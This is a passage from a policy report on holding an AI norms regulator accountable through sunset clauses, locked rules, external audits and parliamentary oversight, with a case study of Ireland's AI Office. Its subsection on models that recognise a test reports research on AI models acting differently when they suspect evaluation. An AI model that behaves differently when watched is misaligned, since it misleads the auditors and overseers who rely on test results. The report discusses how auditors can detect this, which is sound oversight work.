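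Objecting is still easier than it would be in the US, because Parliament or the Council can act alone and nobody can veto the objection. Either can also revoke the powers at any time, or block a particular delegated act, normally within three months of receiving it. In *INS v. Chadha*, the US Supreme Court barred Congress from using most controls of this kind. Delegated acts already in force remain valid after a revocation.

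The Commission has to report on most of the powers by about 1 November 2028, and Parliament then has until about 1 May 2029 to object to a further five-year delegation. This deadline is awkward because voters will elect a new Parliament in June 2029, and Parliament normally holds its last full session in late April of an election year. Members who are campaigning or about to retire will therefore decide whether to let the delegation continue, although the next Parliament could revoke it.

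Article 97 covers decisions such as which AI systems count as high-risk, which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk and what documentation their developers must keep. These decisions affect AI behaviour indirectly, because only developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. But the article does not cover the Commission's guidelines or the code of practice, so it sets no date by which Parliament must review the soft law that developers are most likely to follow.

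The AI Office itself has no expiry date, only reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112*, the official online text of the provision, includes these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works, and whether it needs more powers and resources |
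| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has gone |

The 2026 amendments did not change this timetable. It is limited as an accountability mechanism because the Commission evaluates its own office, and the office faces no consequences if the evaluation is late or unconvincing. The question about a separate agency is still worth asking on a fixed date, because an agency could be more independent of the Commission than the AI Office is now. A reviewer from outside the Commission would have less reason to avoid recommending one.

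### Fixed rules in place of protected regulators

Expiry dates usually weaken a regulator's independence, but a rule that nobody may change before it expires could protect some of it. Mark Jamison, an economist writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how presidents, courts and members of Congress have all eroded regulators' independence in Washington. In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (2026), he argues that other safeguards should make up for the ones that weaken. He thinks one of these, "immutable, but time-bounded rules", could partly replace commissioners' protection from removal.

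He relies on the familiar credibility argument for independent regulators that companies invest more when politicians cannot change the rules afterwards. A locked rule can reassure companies even if the president may dismiss every commissioner, because the replacements cannot rewrite the rule until it expires.

A lock on AI norms could stop a new president from ordering a different norm on abortion in his first month. Congress would have to create the lock by statute, because an agency can normally repeal its own rules if it gives good reasons. A court could still strike down a locked norm, and a later Congress could unlock it.

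A lock does not control enforcement, so new commissioners could ignore breaches by companies they like and investigate the others. They could also reinterpret the norm in guidance unless the lock covered guidance as well.

Choosing the length of the lock is harder. A lock has to last more than four years to protect a norm from a change of president, since a two-year lock would expire while the same president was still in office. But developers release new AI models every few months. If the competing-views rule turned out to spread false balance on climate change, a five-year lock would keep the mistake in place through several generations of chatbots. Jamison's examples are industries such as telecommunications and transport, where equipment lasts for decades and it is more often worth putting up with an outdated rule.

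Congress could allow corrections on narrow grounds, for instance if published tests showed that the norm was making answers less accurate. This would help with a norm on climate change, but commissioners appointed to get rid of a norm would look for a test that gave them an excuse. The lock works best for simple norms that are unlikely to need correction, such as a duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and worst for norms on contested questions, which most need protection from politicians.

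### When the competing-views rule expires

If legislators let the competing-views rule lapse, expecting chatbots to return to something like their earlier behaviour, the change might take a long time. A developer that had put the rule in a system prompt could delete it in a day. But if the developer had trained its graders to reward balanced answers, the model would keep giving them after the rule expired, and the developer would need a reason to pay for retraining. The specification might also keep the old wording, and later models might learn the behaviour from text that earlier models had written.

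The legal reversion point could therefore be 30 while chatbots' answers stayed close to 65 for a year or more. Legislators who wanted the change might conclude that the expiry had failed. Those who had opposed the rule from the start might blame the regulator for answers it no longer had power over.

Developers will also consider the sunset date when deciding how to comply. A company that expects the rule to lapse within a year will probably change its system prompt, which is easy to reverse, rather than retrain its model. Legislators would then learn little from the rule's final year about what a permanent rule would do.

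The regulator can reduce these problems by testing the main models before the rule expires, testing them again six months and a year afterwards, and publishing the answers. Developers should have to report whether they have removed the rule from their specifications. They should be free to keep it, because some may have decided their users like it.

A sunset date in an election year would be worse. Parties would ask candidates whether chatbots should have to present opponents of assisted dying as a "main" view, and each side would cite chatbot transcripts. The regulator might avoid any decision that could become a campaign story.

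In the United States, a regulator's authorization will not expire in a federal election year if it starts in an odd-numbered year and runs for an even number of years, because federal elections fall in even-numbered years. A five-year term starting in 2027 would end in 2032, a presidential election year. Texas avoids the problem because its legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years. Where a prime minister can call an early election, as in Britain, a statute could set the reauthorization vote for 18 months after a new parliament first meets, with an upper limit in case frequent elections keep postponing it.

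### Separate clocks for the regulator and its norms

A single expiry date for an AI norms body and all its norms would be a bad fit, though it would be simple. The body needs time to hire engineers and learn how to test models, so nobody can judge it fairly after two years, but a norm written for one generation of models may be out of date by then. If both expire together, legislators who dislike one norm, such as one on assisted dying, can threaten disclosure rules, the testing staff and every current investigation.

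Separate clocks would let the legislature judge the institution rarely and make the regulator re-examine its norms often.

| | The regulator | Each norm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 12 years | Two to four years, with dates spread out |
| Who renews | The legislature, by a public vote | The regulator, after a new consultation |
| Evidence | An outside review, with auditors' reports and a hearing | New tests on current models |
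| If nobody acts | Norms stay frozen for a year, then end | The norm lapses |
| Main risk | Legislators demand favours in return for renewal | The regulator renews out of habit |

The most important choice is who renews the norms. If legislators voted on each norm every two years, they would have a regular chance to dictate its content, and the regulator would spend its time tracking legislative support. If the regulator renews the norms, it must defend each one with new evidence every two years, but politicians get no additional vote. The legislature could still change a norm by passing an ordinary law, subject to the usual vetoes.

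The weakness of renewal by the regulator is that officials are usually reluctant to admit that their rule failed. The statute could require them to publish new test results and explain why the norm is better than having none. A court could then annul a renewal that simply repeated the old reasons.

A regulator with 12 norms on two-year terms would have to renew six a year. Small developers, disability groups and religious bodies might stop responding to renewal consultations, while large companies could keep responding to all of them. Longer terms for uncontroversial norms would reduce the load. For example, a disclosure rule could last four years and the competing-views rule two, with the competing-views rule first up for renewal soon after the results of the first full year of testing.

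To prevent a transfer of control, the freeze would keep the regulator's norms in force for 12 months if the legislature fails to renew it. During that year, no minister could amend the norms or take over their enforcement. Developers would know which rules applied, and legislators who had missed the deadline by accident, as Congress in effect did with the FCC's auctions, would have time to renew the regulator. After that the norms would expire, and a government that wanted new ones would have to seek them through a public vote.

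## External audits

The outside review before a renewal vote needs evidence that does not come from the regulator, and external auditors can supply it. They can also criticise a regulator that has broken no law.

### Audits of accounts, regulators and companies

The word "audit" is used for three different examinations. One of them, an audit of the accounts, checks whether a regulator's financial statements are correct. Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public bodies for Parliament, decides whether the statements are "true and fair" and, in most cases, whether the body raised and spent its money as Parliament intended. The National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists 413 sets of accounts certified in a year and 23 qualified opinions, in which the auditors recorded a reservation. A clean certificate for an AI norms body would show that its accounts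 were in order, but not whether chatbots had become fairer.

A performance audit examines whether a public body achieves its purpose and uses its money well. British auditors call this "value for money", and the National Audit Office published 61 such reports in one year.

The third kind of external audit examines AI companies or their models. In December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The EU already requires external audits of online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the second round of these audits covered 23 platforms and search engines.

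These auditors examine the companies, not the White House task force or the European Commission. A developer that fully complied with a harmful norm could still receive a clean report. Company audits therefore help hold a regulator to account only by providing evidence of whether its norms work.

### How a performance audit works

The closest existing example to an audit of an AI norms body is a review of Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In 2020 the government chose Ofcom to enforce a planned law requiring online services to reduce illegal content and content that harms children. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* examined whether Ofcom and the responsible government department were ready, and was published in July 2023, three months before the bill became law.

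The head of the UK's National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, decides what the office examines, though he must consider suggestions from the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has less freedom. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* states that 96% of the resources for its audits and other studies went to work that Congress had requested or required. A senator who disliked an AI norms body's approach to abortion could request an audit a few months before a vote on renewing the body. Even if the auditors did an honest job, the regulator might feel pressured by the request and its timing.

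Auditors need a standard that existed before the audit. When the National Audit Office audited Ofcom, it used its own 2021 guide to effective regulation. It checked whether the planned rules were clear and robust, whether Ofcom's interventions would be proportionate and timely, and whether anyone had arranged to measure the results. The auditors could apply these criteria without deciding which posts are harmful.

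British law gives the Comptroller and Auditor General a right to see the documents he reasonably needs. Between December 2022 and April 2023, his staff held more than 25 interviews for an audit of Ofcom, nine of them with Ofcom officials. They also spoke to companies that would have to obey the rules, including Google, Meta and Roblox. They read budgets, risk reports and the minutes of Ofcom's programme board, and checked what interviewees told them against other sources.

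The auditors concluded that Ofcom had made a good start. It had 346 people working on online safety but expected to need more than 450, and it had not yet secured money for the extra staff. It might have to regulate more than 100,000 services, most of them based abroad. The department's consultants had found a lack of robust baseline data from before the rules took effect, and the department had acknowledged that many of the harms had no standard definition or reliable measure. Much of the later data would come from the companies, and Ofcom had already found weaknesses in the data video platforms gave it.

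Auditors normally show the audited body a draft so that it can dispute the facts. The Public Accounts Committee may then hold a hearing, to which the government replies in writing. The hearing can take place within weeks of the audit report. The National Audit Office published *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026), which covers Ofcom and two other regulators, on 10 June, and the Public Accounts Committee (2026) took evidence on it on 29 June.

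Auditors return later to check whether the regulator followed their recommendations. The Ofcom audit made seven recommendations, one of them to the department. The auditors asked Ofcom to manage public expectations, partly because some people might not realise that it would have no specific power over individual posts. They also asked it to make sure companies' data was good enough to show whether the rules were working.

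The audit could not establish whether online safety rules reduce harm, because none were yet in force. But it did point out the missing baseline while there was still time to address it. For the same reason, an AI norms body should have its first performance audit before it adopts its first norm.

### What happens to recommendations

Audit offices publish impressive figures about their recommendations, but the figures measure different things.

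| Auditor | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office | Recommendations that the government accepted or partly accepted, six years to March 2025 | 96% |
| US GAO | Recommendations that agencies had carried out after five years, reported for 2025 | 77% |
| Australian National Audit Office | Recommendations that one regulator accepted in full, 2025 | 9 of 10 |

The Australian row comes from the Australian National Audit Office's *Effectiveness of the NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission's regulatory functions* (2025), an audit of the body that oversees disability services. The auditors rated the regulator "partly effective" and found that it had no framework for deciding which risks to tackle first. The regulator agreed to nine of the ten recommendations and accepted the other in principle.

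A regulator can accept a recommendation without immediately acting on it, so the American figure is the most informative. GAO checks on its recommendations at least once a year, and its target was to have 80% implemented. It blamed the shortfall on problems that are growing more complex and often involve several agencies. In 2025 it began giving agencies five years instead of four to implement recommendations, so the new figure is not comparable with earlier ones.

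A 77% implementation rate does not show that audits caused that much improvement. GAO calculates the rate itself and counts a rewritten form the same as a rebuilt inspection system. Auditors may also avoid recommendations that they expect an agency to refuse, and some agencies would have made the changes without an audit.

Repeat audits of the same subject are a better test of whether regulators improve. In 2017 and 2019, the National Audit Office examined how British regulators protect consumers and found that none had defined clearly enough what it wanted to achieve for them. A third audit in 2026 found that the regulators' performance measures still did not match consumers' experience (Water Briefing, 2026). Only a third of eligible broadband customers who were struggling with bills knew about cheaper tariffs, and Ofcom did not routinely monitor awareness. The committee's chair acknowledged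 some progress, but the basic problem remained after three audits in nine years.

An auditor of the competing-views rule would probably begin with the same complaint, that the regulator had never defined success. Auditors cannot force the regulator to define it. They rely on a committee to ask why a recommendation is still open, or on legislators to consider open recommendations when they vote on renewal.

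### Why auditors leave policy alone

Auditors usually examine how well a public body carries out a policy and leave the policy itself to elected politicians. The British statute under which Ofcom was audited does not entitle the Comptroller and Auditor General to question "the merits of the policy objectives" of the bodies he examines. In November 2022 the government dropped proposed duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after complaints about free expression. The National Audit Office treated this as a change Ofcom had to plan for and took no position on whether it was wise.

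The European Court of Auditors, which despite its name is not a court, published its first audit of the EU's antitrust enforcers in 2020. The Star's *Uphill battle for EU antitrust regulators versus Big Tech* (2020) reports the auditors' view that the enforcers struggled to deal with dominant technology companies because effective remedies were hard to find. The auditors could reach that conclusion without deciding whether Google had broken the law, a question then before the EU's judges.

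The US Federal Reserve has the best-known exemption from audit. In 1978 Congress gave GAO power to audit it but excluded "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters". GAO can examine how the Federal Reserve supervises banks but cannot assess whether it was right to raise interest rates.

Supporters of the exemption fear that legislators would order an audit after every unpopular interest rate increase, and that officials would start setting rates with the auditors in mind. Opponents reply that the exemption prevents GAO from examining the central bank's most important decisions. The House of Representatives voted to lift the exemption in 2012 and 2014, but the Senate blocked a similar bill in 2016.

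After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress compromised by ordering a one-off audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011, when its work could no longer influence the loans, and made seven recommendations on subjects such as conflicts of interest and contracts awarded without competition.

An exemption as wide as the Federal Reserve's would be a mistake for an AI norms body, because auditors could not test whether its norms worked. It would be enough to bar auditors from commenting on pending drafts or saying which views on topics such as assisted dying count as "main", while letting them examine any norm that had been in force for a year. If audit dates were fixed, legislators could not request an audit as a punishment.

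Policy is harder to separate from performance for AI behaviour than for tyres or bank loans. An auditor who tests balance by counting the words given to each side, for example, has assumed that balance means equal space. To avoid making policy, auditors should start from the regulator's published definition. If the definition is vague, they can report their findings under two or three reasonable readings so that legislators can see how much the choice of reading changes the results.

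### The trouble with counting

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the classic criticism of audit in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors usually inspect an organisation's own systems for checking its work rather than the work itself, and that the organisation learns to produce whatever those systems record. Sometimes the paperwork has little to do with the real job. In other cases staff work to the measures and neglect whatever isn't measured.

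In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed in 2006 that one service's records contained a suspicious spike in response times just below eight minutes, and inspectors found that some services had altered their times. Response times did improve in many places, but the published figures overstated the improvement.

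In the example of the committee hearing, the regulator replied that nine in ten answers now mention at least two positions on a contested question. Auditors would like that figure because anyone can check it, but a developer could reach it by adding "some people disagree" to one-sided answers. The committee member who complained about warm wording had noticed a real problem that the figure doesn't measure.

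Audit offices that report the financial benefits of their work have a reason to concentrate on savings. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for 2025, and the UK's National Audit Office claims £24 in benefits for every £1 it spent. An audit of how chatbots discuss assisted dying would add nothing to either figure. GAO separately counts non-financial improvements, which reduces the temptation to focus on savings but may not remove it.

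Auditors could read a few hundred randomly chosen answers from AI systems in full, publish them with comments, and change the test questions every year so that developers cannot prepare for them. This would be better than refusing to count anything, which would leave legislators with only anecdotes.

### Whether a norm changed the models

An auditor reviewing the competing-views rule after two years has to find out whether it changed chatbots' answers, whether the change did what the regulator intended, and whether it favoured one side.

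#### Access

Auditors can start with the public version of a chatbot, which shows them what users see, but developers can update it without notice, and its answers may depend on a user's earlier conversations. A programming interface lets auditors send thousands of questions in an hour, but it usually leaves out the consumer product's system prompt and filters.

To trace a change in a model's behaviour to its cause, auditors would need each version of the specification, the system prompt and the instructions to graders, along with a copy of the model saved just before the developer began training it to follow the rule. Auditors' legal right of access normally covers the regulator's files, but nearly all of this material belongs to developers. The statute should therefore require large developers to keep these records and to let auditors test old models on the developer's own computers, so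 that the models never leave the company.

The duty to keep records should begin before the regulator publishes a draft rule. Cautious developers may respond to the draft, so a baseline taken when the final rule takes effect could miss part of the change.

Few audit offices could do this work alone. About two-thirds of the National Audit Office's 1,100 staff are accountants or trainee accountants. Britain's best public-sector testers of AI models work at the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, so a legislature that wants a fully independent audit would have to hire engineers or pay a university.

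#### Before and after

Because developers change many things between versions, auditors should also measure something the rule does not cover. For example, they could test the same models on contested moral questions and on ordinary personal dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, and record how often answers present at least two views.

| Type of question | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
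|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions, which the rule covers | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Personal dilemmas, which it does not | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | 20 points |

This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that, without the rule, both kinds of answer would have changed by the same amount. It probably understates the rule's effect, because a model trained to present several views on assisted dying may start doing so for careers as well. Auditors could check the estimate against a model sold only in countries without the rule, if one exists.

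A large number of answers can also create false confidence. The regulator in the example asked each model 300 questions, 20 times each, which produced 6,000 answers per model. The repetitions show how much a model's answers to the same question vary, but the sample still contains only 300 questions. If those questions are badly chosen, repeating them more often would not help.

System prompts are easier to study. Auditors can run the same model with and without the sentence a developer added to comply, and any systematic difference comes from that sentence.

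#### Whether the change served its purpose

The rule is meant to help people understand contested questions, but counting the views in an answer does not test whether it does. Auditors could randomly assign 2,000 volunteers to discuss assisted dying with either the old model or the new one, then ask each to explain the case for and against. People who hold each view would judge whether the explanation was fair, without knowing which model the volunteer had used.

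The same experiment could settle a dispute inside the regulator. One member dissented because she thought longer answers would discourage people from reading any of the arguments. If volunteers with the new model stop reading halfway and explain the debate no better, she was right, and the regulator no longer has its main reason for the rule.

#### Graders who disagree

Someone has to decide whether an answer is balanced, and people often disagree. Suppose two graders read 100 answers and each calls 60 balanced and 40 one-sided. They agree on 66 of them, which sounds respectable. But two people who handed out those labels at random would agree on about 52, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, counts only what goes beyond chance:

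(0.66 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means that graders agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers usually want a kappa well over 0.6 before they rely on a set of labels, so a regulator whose graders fall short of that could say little about whether a particular answer was balanced. Auditors should publish kappa next to any headline result.

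Clearer instructions can raise agreement when graders are confused, but not when they hold different values. Averaging their scores in the second case would be a mistake because it would hide the disagreement. If 85% of people who support assisted dying think an answer states their case fairly, but only 50% of opponents think it states theirs fairly, the gap is the result to report, and auditors can report it without deciding which side is right.

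Surveys of this kind are practical. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to see a left-wing slant, though Republicans saw more of it. People saw less slant in answers the models gave after being told to be neutral. The study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer may look slanted to someone whose party disputes the facts, so auditors should exclude questions about settled facts, such as the cause of climate change, from the comparison.

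Graders' standards can also drift over two years. Auditors can check for this by storing a copy of a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, because the copy never changes. If graders score its 2028 answers lower in 2030 than they did in 2028, they have become stricter.

#### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Auditors of AI models face a related difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to.

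The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic has looked inside its own models for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these signs appeared to be connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model.

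Recognising a test does not necessarily change the result, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour would differ if it did not suspect a test. These were also safety tests. A plain question about assisted dying gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, though a question worded like an exam paper may give many.

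When a norm covers how models present competing views, models may give carefully balanced answers to auditors and livelier, more one-sided ones to ordinary users. Auditors can test for this by comparing answers to formal questions with answers to questions written as users write them, with spelling mistakes and personal details. They could also ask developers to run the auditors' grading software on a random sample of real conversations and return only the totals. This would protect users' privacy, but auditors would need to be able to check which conversations the developer had included. If the totals differ greatly from the test results, legislators should rely on the totals.

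### Auditing the regulator's own AI

A regulator that sets norms for AI would almost certainly use AI to sort public comments, choose which developers to investigate and grade the tens of thousands of answers its tests produce. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses of AI in US federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact".

Caputo argues that agencies should document each system's purpose, tests and versions in a file that courts can examine. When judges review a decision made with AI, they should check whether the agency audited the system against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of trusting its expertise. One such audit can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not rise with every case. The weakness, which Power identified, is that an agency may produce a reassuring audit if it knows judges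 will look for one, so an external auditor should choose at least some of the tests.

A regulator that uses an AI grader can change a norm by accident. Suppose it replaces its grading model with a newer one, and the share of answers that pass as balanced falls from 80% to 65%, although the answers are the same. Developers now face a stricter norm, and nobody has consulted them. Caputo proposes requiring an agency to go through a new procedure when an update to its AI amounts to amending the rule the AI applies. Auditors can help enforce this by running the same answers through both versions of the grader.

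The choice of grading model matters too, because the most capable models come from companies that the regulator oversees. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own text above text from other models or from people, and that the bias grew with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. A regulator that graded every chatbot with one company's model might therefore unintentionally favour that company. Auditors can test for this by having models from several developers, and some human readers, score the same answers without being told which model wrote them.

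Mistakes in sorting comments are easier to find. Auditors can have people read a random sample of 500 comments that the software marked as insignificant. If ten raise a serious objection that the regulator never answered, about 2% of all the comments marked insignificant probably do. In the United States, a developer could use one of those comments to challenge a binding norm in court.

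## How the tools work together: the AI Office of Ireland and a worked design

An audit can uncover a mistake that would never reach a court, and a hearing can push the regulator to act on it. The tools can also interfere with each other. The law that founded Ireland's new AI regulator combines some form of every tool except a sunset clause.

### The AI Office of Ireland

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, created the office (Oifig IS na hÉireann in Irish) through its *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026). The president signed the act on 21 July 2026, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought nearly all of it into force ten days later. By 6 August the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, had approved a chairperson and six other board members, according to PRII's *Minister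 Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026).

The office mainly coordinates other bodies. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for Irish legislators, lists 15 regulators, ministers and other authorities that share responsibility for the EU's AI Act in Ireland, from the central bank to the railway regulator. The office encourages them to apply the law consistently, helps them share information and find technical experts, and keeps a register of serious incidents. It also promotes AI innovation.

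The AI Office of Ireland does not write norms on how AI systems should handle contested questions. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine comes from the EU AI Act, and Irish authorities only enforce it. A 2026 note by the law firm Matheson, *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law*, reported a plan to make the office an enforcer as well.

The act's accountability provisions are unusually detailed.

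| Subject | What the act provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The office is independent in its functions | It must have regard to government policy |
| Directions | The minister can order it in writing to comply with government AI policy, and must lay the order before both houses of parliament | Directions cannot cover fines, coordination, information sharing, joint investigations or access to experts |
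| Added functions | The minister can give the office more work by order | Either house can annul the order within 21 sitting days |
| Board terms | The minister appoints seven members for up to five years, from candidates whom the state's recruitment service recommends | The first board did not need a recommendation |
| Board removal | The minister must give the member reasons and 30 working days to reply, and consider the board's views | The grounds include the board's "effective and efficient performance" |
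| Chief executive | The board appoints and removes the chief executive, and its reasons for a removal go to parliament | The minister must consent to the appointment, and chose the first one |
| Public Accounts Committee | The chief executive must give evidence on spending, efficiency and how the office evaluates its own work | The chief executive may not comment on the merits of government policy |
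| Other committees | The chief executive must attend on request to explain the office's general administration | The same ban applies, and matters before a court are excluded |
| Accounts | The state's auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, audits them, and they go to parliament | The minister specifies their form |
| Reports | Parliament receives an annual report and, every three years, a strategy | The office reviews its own past work |
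| Money and staff | The minister decides how much to advance each year and must approve staff numbers | The public expenditure minister must agree |
| Fines | An independent adjudicator gives written reasons, and no fine takes effect until the High Court confirms it | If nobody appeals, the court must accept the adjudicator's facts |

Court oversight of fines is the strongest part. A company has 28 working days to appeal, and the High Court can annul a decision for a serious error of law or fact or for unfair procedure. It can also substitute its own decision. The authority that brought the case may decline to adopt a finding that the company broke the law, but it must accept a finding that the company did not. The fines go to the state, so no authority profits from imposing them.

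However, the commencement order left out the two lines that bring the media regulator and the data protection regulator into this procedure, so when the act came into force, neither regulator could yet send cases to its adjudicators. These are the Irish bodies most likely to deal with what chatbots tell people.

### Objections to the Irish design

Ministers' power to direct the office would matter much more if the office wrote norms for AI behaviour. Suppose a minister used the power to add functions to give the office the job of publishing guidance on balanced chatbot answers. The ban on directions would not cover this new function, so the minister could order the office to follow government policy when writing the guidance. Parliament would receive a copy of the direction, but the act does not let either house annul it. By this report's definition of control, the minister would control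 the norm.

The removal rules are better but uneven. A board member facing removal gets reasons and a chance to reply, much as the US Supreme Court required for Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve. But a minister could describe almost any disagreement as a threat to the board's effectiveness. A member who wants a second term also needs the minister's approval. Parliament must see the reasons when the board dismisses a chief executive, but the act does not require the minister to show parliament the reasons for dismissing a board member, which are more likely to be political.

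Committees can learn how the office is run, but less about whether the instructions it receives are wise. If a minister directed it to promote AI in schools and the chief executive thought this was a mistake, she could not tell the committee. Irish statutes often include this restriction, which keeps officials out of party politics. It would go too far for an AI norms body, because the person who has to carry out a bad direction is the most useful witness on it.

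Outsiders will also struggle to obtain documents. Lynch and Davis report that freedom of information law covers only records about the general administration of the office's functions. A company that receives notice of a finding against it commits an offence if it tells anyone else before the authority publishes the finding or gives permission. This rule protects companies from premature publicity, but it also stops a developer from complaining publicly about unfair treatment by an authority.

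The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and eight other bodies depend on the enforcing authority to test high-risk AI systems. They can ask for technical tests if the paperwork does not show whether a system violates people's rights. The Irish act requires the authority only to consider the request and reply with what it proposes to do, whereas under the EU's act the authority "shall organise" the testing. Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems, so the commission could not use this power to question their political answers.

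Civil liberties campaigners in Ireland have often complained about a different failure, a regulator that is independent but slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98% of the major European privacy cases referred to Ireland's data protection regulator remained unresolved. The regulator disputed the figure. If the council was right, protecting a regulator from ministers does little for the public unless someone also asks why its cases take so long. That scrutiny may be especially important for an office that has to promote innovation while it coordinates enforcement.

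Parliament had little time to fix these problems. The government published the bill on 19 June 2026, and Lynch and Davis finished their briefing four days later, the day before the first main debate. They dropped a planned detailed comparison with other EU countries for lack of time. A parliamentary committee had held hearings on an earlier outline of the bill on four days between February and May, but had not yet published its report. Matheson notes that legislators passed no amendments.

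The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes the office as "an independent statutory body", and Burke called it "strong" and "independent". The limits on ministerial directions partly support this, since a minister cannot use a direction to influence a fine or the coordination of enforcement. Elected politicians can also reasonably decide how strongly the state promotes AI. The design suits an office that coordinates other regulators, but it would need changes before anyone asked the office to write norms on abortion or assisted dying.

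### When the tools get in each other's way

The Irish office answers to two ministers, its own board, at least two kinds of parliamentary committee and the state's auditor, and the courts review decisions in the system it coordinates. *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), by the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, describes what can happen to an organisation that answers to too many parties, using the case of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet domain names. Governments, businesses and ordinary internet users all wanted ICANN to be accountable, but they meant different things by "accountable".

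Koppell distinguished five meanings of accountability: revealing what the organisation did, facing consequences, obeying superiors, following the rules and meeting the needs of the people it serves. An organisation that tries to satisfy all five can swing between them and satisfy nobody, which he called "multiple accountabilities disorder". ICANN let internet users elect five directors in 2000, then abandoned the elections two years later.

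A regulator with a rule on competing views could easily develop the same problem. Auditors would ask for a measurable definition, such as at least two views in every answer, and developers would ask for a short list of contested questions. A committee might want the regulator to add whichever question is in the news, while a court would want it to treat similar questions alike. If the regulator adds a question after each hearing and removes one after each lawsuit, developers will wait for the next change instead of retraining their models.

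Adding forums does not always increase accountability, because each can assume that another is checking. The founding statute should assign each forum a specific question. Courts could decide whether a norm is lawful and properly reasoned. Auditors could assess whether it works. Legislators could decide whether the country should have it, and legislate accordingly.

#### Reasons for judges

Court review encourages regulators to write for judges. A statement of reasons that has to survive a lawsuit tends to be long, defensive and hard for a user to follow. It may also be less honest, because if the regulator publishes a dissent or admits that its graders disagreed about a third of the answers, the developer's lawyers will quote that against it.

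Hiding the disagreement is riskier for the regulator than admitting it, as the imagined European lawsuit showed, but only if someone finds out. The statute could reduce the temptation to hide it by providing that courts may not annul a norm solely because the regulator admitted uncertainty. Judges could then ask whether the norm makes sense given that uncertainty. The regulator should also publish a two-page version for the public and test whether a few dozen people who read it can explain why the norm exists.

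#### Hearings and lawsuits

Legislators can use hearings to reopen cases that courts have settled. Suppose an adjudicator fines a developer for breaking the competing-views rule and the High Court confirms the fine. At a hearing six months later, a legislator from the developer's constituency asks the regulator's chair to "look again" at how it treated a local employer. If the chair agrees, other developers will learn that finding a friendly legislator is cheaper than appealing.

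The Irish act prevents a different version of this problem by barring committees from requiring the chief executive to discuss a matter that is before a court or tribunal. But a broad ban can block legitimate questions, because a developer that sued over a norm could keep it out of committee hearings until the case ended, perhaps for years. If the committee and the chief executive disagree about whether the ban applies, either side can ask the High Court to decide, and the chief executive must not discuss the matter in the meantime. An AI norms body needs a narrower ban that covers the facts and penalty in a particular developer's case but not the norm itself.

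Short expiry dates also make court challenges less effective. If a norm lasts two years and a lawsuit takes 18 months, a successful challenge ends the norm only six months early. The regulator could also let the norm lapse, adopt a similar one and force the developer to sue again. A judgment against a norm should therefore bind the regulator when it writes the replacement.

### What kind of scrutiny improves decisions

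Psychologists have tested when expecting to explain themselves makes people think more carefully. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify their views to a person whose politics they did not know, some to a known liberal or conservative, and the rest to nobody. People who knew the listener's politics tended to shift their views towards the listener's. People who expected a listener with unknown politics thought in more complex ways and considered more sides of the issue.

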